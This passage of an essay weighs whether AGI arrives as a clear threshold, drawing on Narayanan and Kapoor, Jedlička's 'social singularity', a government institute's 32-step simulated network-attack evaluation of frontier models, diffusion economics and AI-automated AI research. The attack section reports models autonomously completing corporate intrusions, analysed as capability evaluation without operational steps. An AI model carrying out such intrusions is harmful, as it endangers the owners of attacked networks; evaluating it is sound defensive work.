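Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the moment. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it soon affected the war. They argue that AGI would be less obvious and its effects less immediate, and that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses or governments.

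Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects on the world, its inner workings and its behaviour in tests. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects depends on the world as well as the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe whether a system understands anything. Test scores are easy to observe, but a developer can raise them without making the system more useful. They conclude that people can identify AGI only after seeing what the system did.

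This is close to Pinch and Bijker's argument about success, except that Narayanan and Kapoor treat capability as an intrinsic property of an AI system. In their view, people control the system's power, meaning what it is able to change, because people decide whether to give it a bank account or a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore say that a model really is better at chess than its users and still deny that this determines what happens next.

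Their argument works well against AGI as a milestone, but the lack of a clear threshold for AGI does not rule out clear thresholds for narrower abilities. Declaring that AGI has arrived could also still have consequences, because people act on their beliefs, even vague ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops this point. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes control of society from people who hardly resist. He draws on SCOT and on studies of protest, institutions and psychology, and expects interpretation and conflict to redirect events.

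Jedlička's simplest example of an expectation changing the outcome is a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, however healthy it was. He thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could work similarly, although it could also prevent what people expect. He uses "social singularity" for a reaction to an expected breakthrough that is strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen years before the breakthrough, or without one.

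In August 2026, Axios reported that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI. It also reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios called these changes the clearest institutional evidence that "AI's architects see something extraordinary approaching". They are good evidence of what these people expect, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

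A missing capability also differs from a bank's solvency because belief cannot directly change it. Depositors who lose confidence can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money, but confidence in a model will not make it remember what it learned yesterday, although that confidence may attract funding for the research that does. Jedlička criticised forecasts of smooth decline, and his criticism applies equally to forecasts of a sudden technical breakthrough that society simply receives. He admits that he has not specified when each mechanism becomes decisive. Until someone does, almost any outcome, including a smooth one, will fit his account.

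### A network attack in 32 steps

Some thresholds can be crossed whether or not people agree that they have been. If an intruder takes over a company's network, the takeover is real even if the company denies that the intruder was capable of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated attack of this kind, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

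The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the new Anthropic model completed an average of 22 steps of an attack and finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps and never finished. The average number of steps rose by about a third, but Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack.

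Gradual improvement can produce such a result. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and an attempt ends at the first failure. If the chance of completing each step is *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*³², and the average number of steps completed is *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*).

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
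| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When the model's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its success rate on the whole task nearly quadruples, without any new ability. Someone who saw only the completed attacks might still search for an added capability that made the difference.

Working backwards with the formula, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6 per cent. So Mythos Preview may have failed about half as often at each step. If so, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22 per cent of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46 per cent. They actually finished none and 30 per cent. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain both shortfalls, but one or two unusually hard steps could also have stopped many attempts. Learning to get past such a step would be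 a very small-scale example of gaining a missing capability. The averages are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The institute's other findings favour general improvement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of progress in programming and independent work. A month after the first results, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 out of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. Rival companies would be unlikely to discover the same missing capability within weeks of each other, but both could have been making steady progress with similar methods.

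The same report does not rule out more abrupt progress. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, and the institute said it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The amount of work testers allow a model also affects when it first succeeds. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing a step on each try. If the limit allows four tries per step, the model will finish 13 per cent of its attacks. With five tries it will finish 36 per cent, and with six, 60 per cent. A higher token limit could therefore have led to an earlier first complete attack without any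 change to the model.

Once the budget is fixed, however, the attack either succeeds or fails, whatever observers think. They can reasonably disagree about how often it has to succeed. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 95 per cent of the time, an attacker who can make ten attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A firm that used the same model for a 32-step payroll process would see it fail about four times in five, so the model would be useful to attackers long before it was useful for payroll.

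The simulation was easier than most real attacks because the network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. For these reasons, the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. A real attacker who set off an alarm on the first attempt might be stopped before making nine more.

Mathematics has clearer thresholds. At Thanksgiving 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to agree that the statement being proved is the Riemann Hypothesis, but it is short enough for them to read themselves. If the report is right,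 the conjecture went from unproved to proved, but that is no evidence that the same system could prepare a small firm's tax return, which was the test Patel had chosen.

### Why use lags behind ability

Even if AI crosses a clear threshold in ability, the economic effects may take a long time to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. They expect the same of AI, whatever any single model can do.

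Recent figures show a gap of this kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated, in findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect on profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

A bottleneck would explain the software figures. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 77 per cent as long as before, and the firm can release 30 per cent more. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent.

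Patel draws the opposite conclusion from a similar gap. In December 2025 he called slow diffusion a "cope for missing capabilities". He quoted a post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how highly skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Patel added that firms take on new people all the time, although hiring is risky. If models were like human workers, he argued, firms would take them on faster than any employee, since models could read all of a company's files within minutes and a firm could copy one that worked well. His example was a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model for this would be easy. But it was not worth building a separate training process for one laboratory's slides, and another for the next small task, when a person could simply learn both.

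The comparison with immigrants leaves out how much of an economy already suits human workers. A manager knows how to supervise a new colleague, and employment law sets out who is responsible when one makes a costly mistake. Firms are still working out both for AI. But Patel has a point about the remaining 64 per cent of the software job. A system that learned on the job could also take over the reviewing and testing, which would remove the bottleneck.

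This makes the flat profit figures hard to interpret. Slow diffusion would produce them, but so would a missing capability, because on the all-or-nothing view little changes until that capability is added. McKinsey's figure is also crude, since it counts a firm the same way whether its reported gain is small or large. A better test would compare adoption across jobs. Where a model can already do a whole job, the missing-capability view predicts quick adoption, while the diffusion view still predicts delay.

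### Where the bicycle comparison fails

A bicycle needs a rider, so people who disliked the high-wheeler could defeat it by not buying one. AI systems can act without a person performing each step. In the institute's simulation, people directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, but it carried out the steps itself. Whether such an attack worked on a real network would not depend on whether the network's owners accepted the technology. Villagers who disliked cyclists could at least push a stick into the wheels of a passing bicycle, but one model can attack many networks at once.

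Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people still choose how much power to give these systems, and that businesses have good reasons to supervise them. That is probably true of most firms, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who also choose how much power to give these systems but have different reasons for their choices.

The other difference is that AI systems already help to build their successors, which high-wheeled bicycles could not do. A laboratory that uses its own model for research does not have to wait for customers or regulators to accept it. Like John Keen, who raced on the bicycles he made, the laboratory is both maker and user, but its model also does some of the building. The table applies the earlier calculation about software releases to AI research, assuming that AI does part of the work 100 times as fast as people do.

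| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

When AI automates AI research, the last tasks automated add far more speed than the early ones. If AI does its share 100 times as fast as people, automating nine tenths of the work instead of half raises the overall speed from about 2 times to about 9 times, and automating the final tenth raises it to 100 times. If the missing-capability claim fits any part of the history of AI, it will probably be this one. But Narayanan and Kapoor mention two bottlenecks, the cost of computing and the time it takes to collect data from the real world. If those account for a tenth of the work, research cannot become more than ten times as fast, however capable the model is. They concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it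 might bring "some discontinuities in impact", so they want early-warning systems for it, separate from any test for AGI.

Patel and his critics disagree about whether research could reach that stage without continual learning. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. He thinks models could make up for learning slowly by using enormous amounts of computing and learning once for all copies. Patel finds this very implausible. He doubts that a system without a child's learning ability will solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century, and he compares the plan to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume.

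Greenblatt also estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that could match the best human learners on the same amount of computing would therefore overtake them almost immediately. Greenblatt therefore expected either that learning so efficiently will take a machine far more computing than it takes a brain, or that the first machines to learn on the job will do so rather badly.
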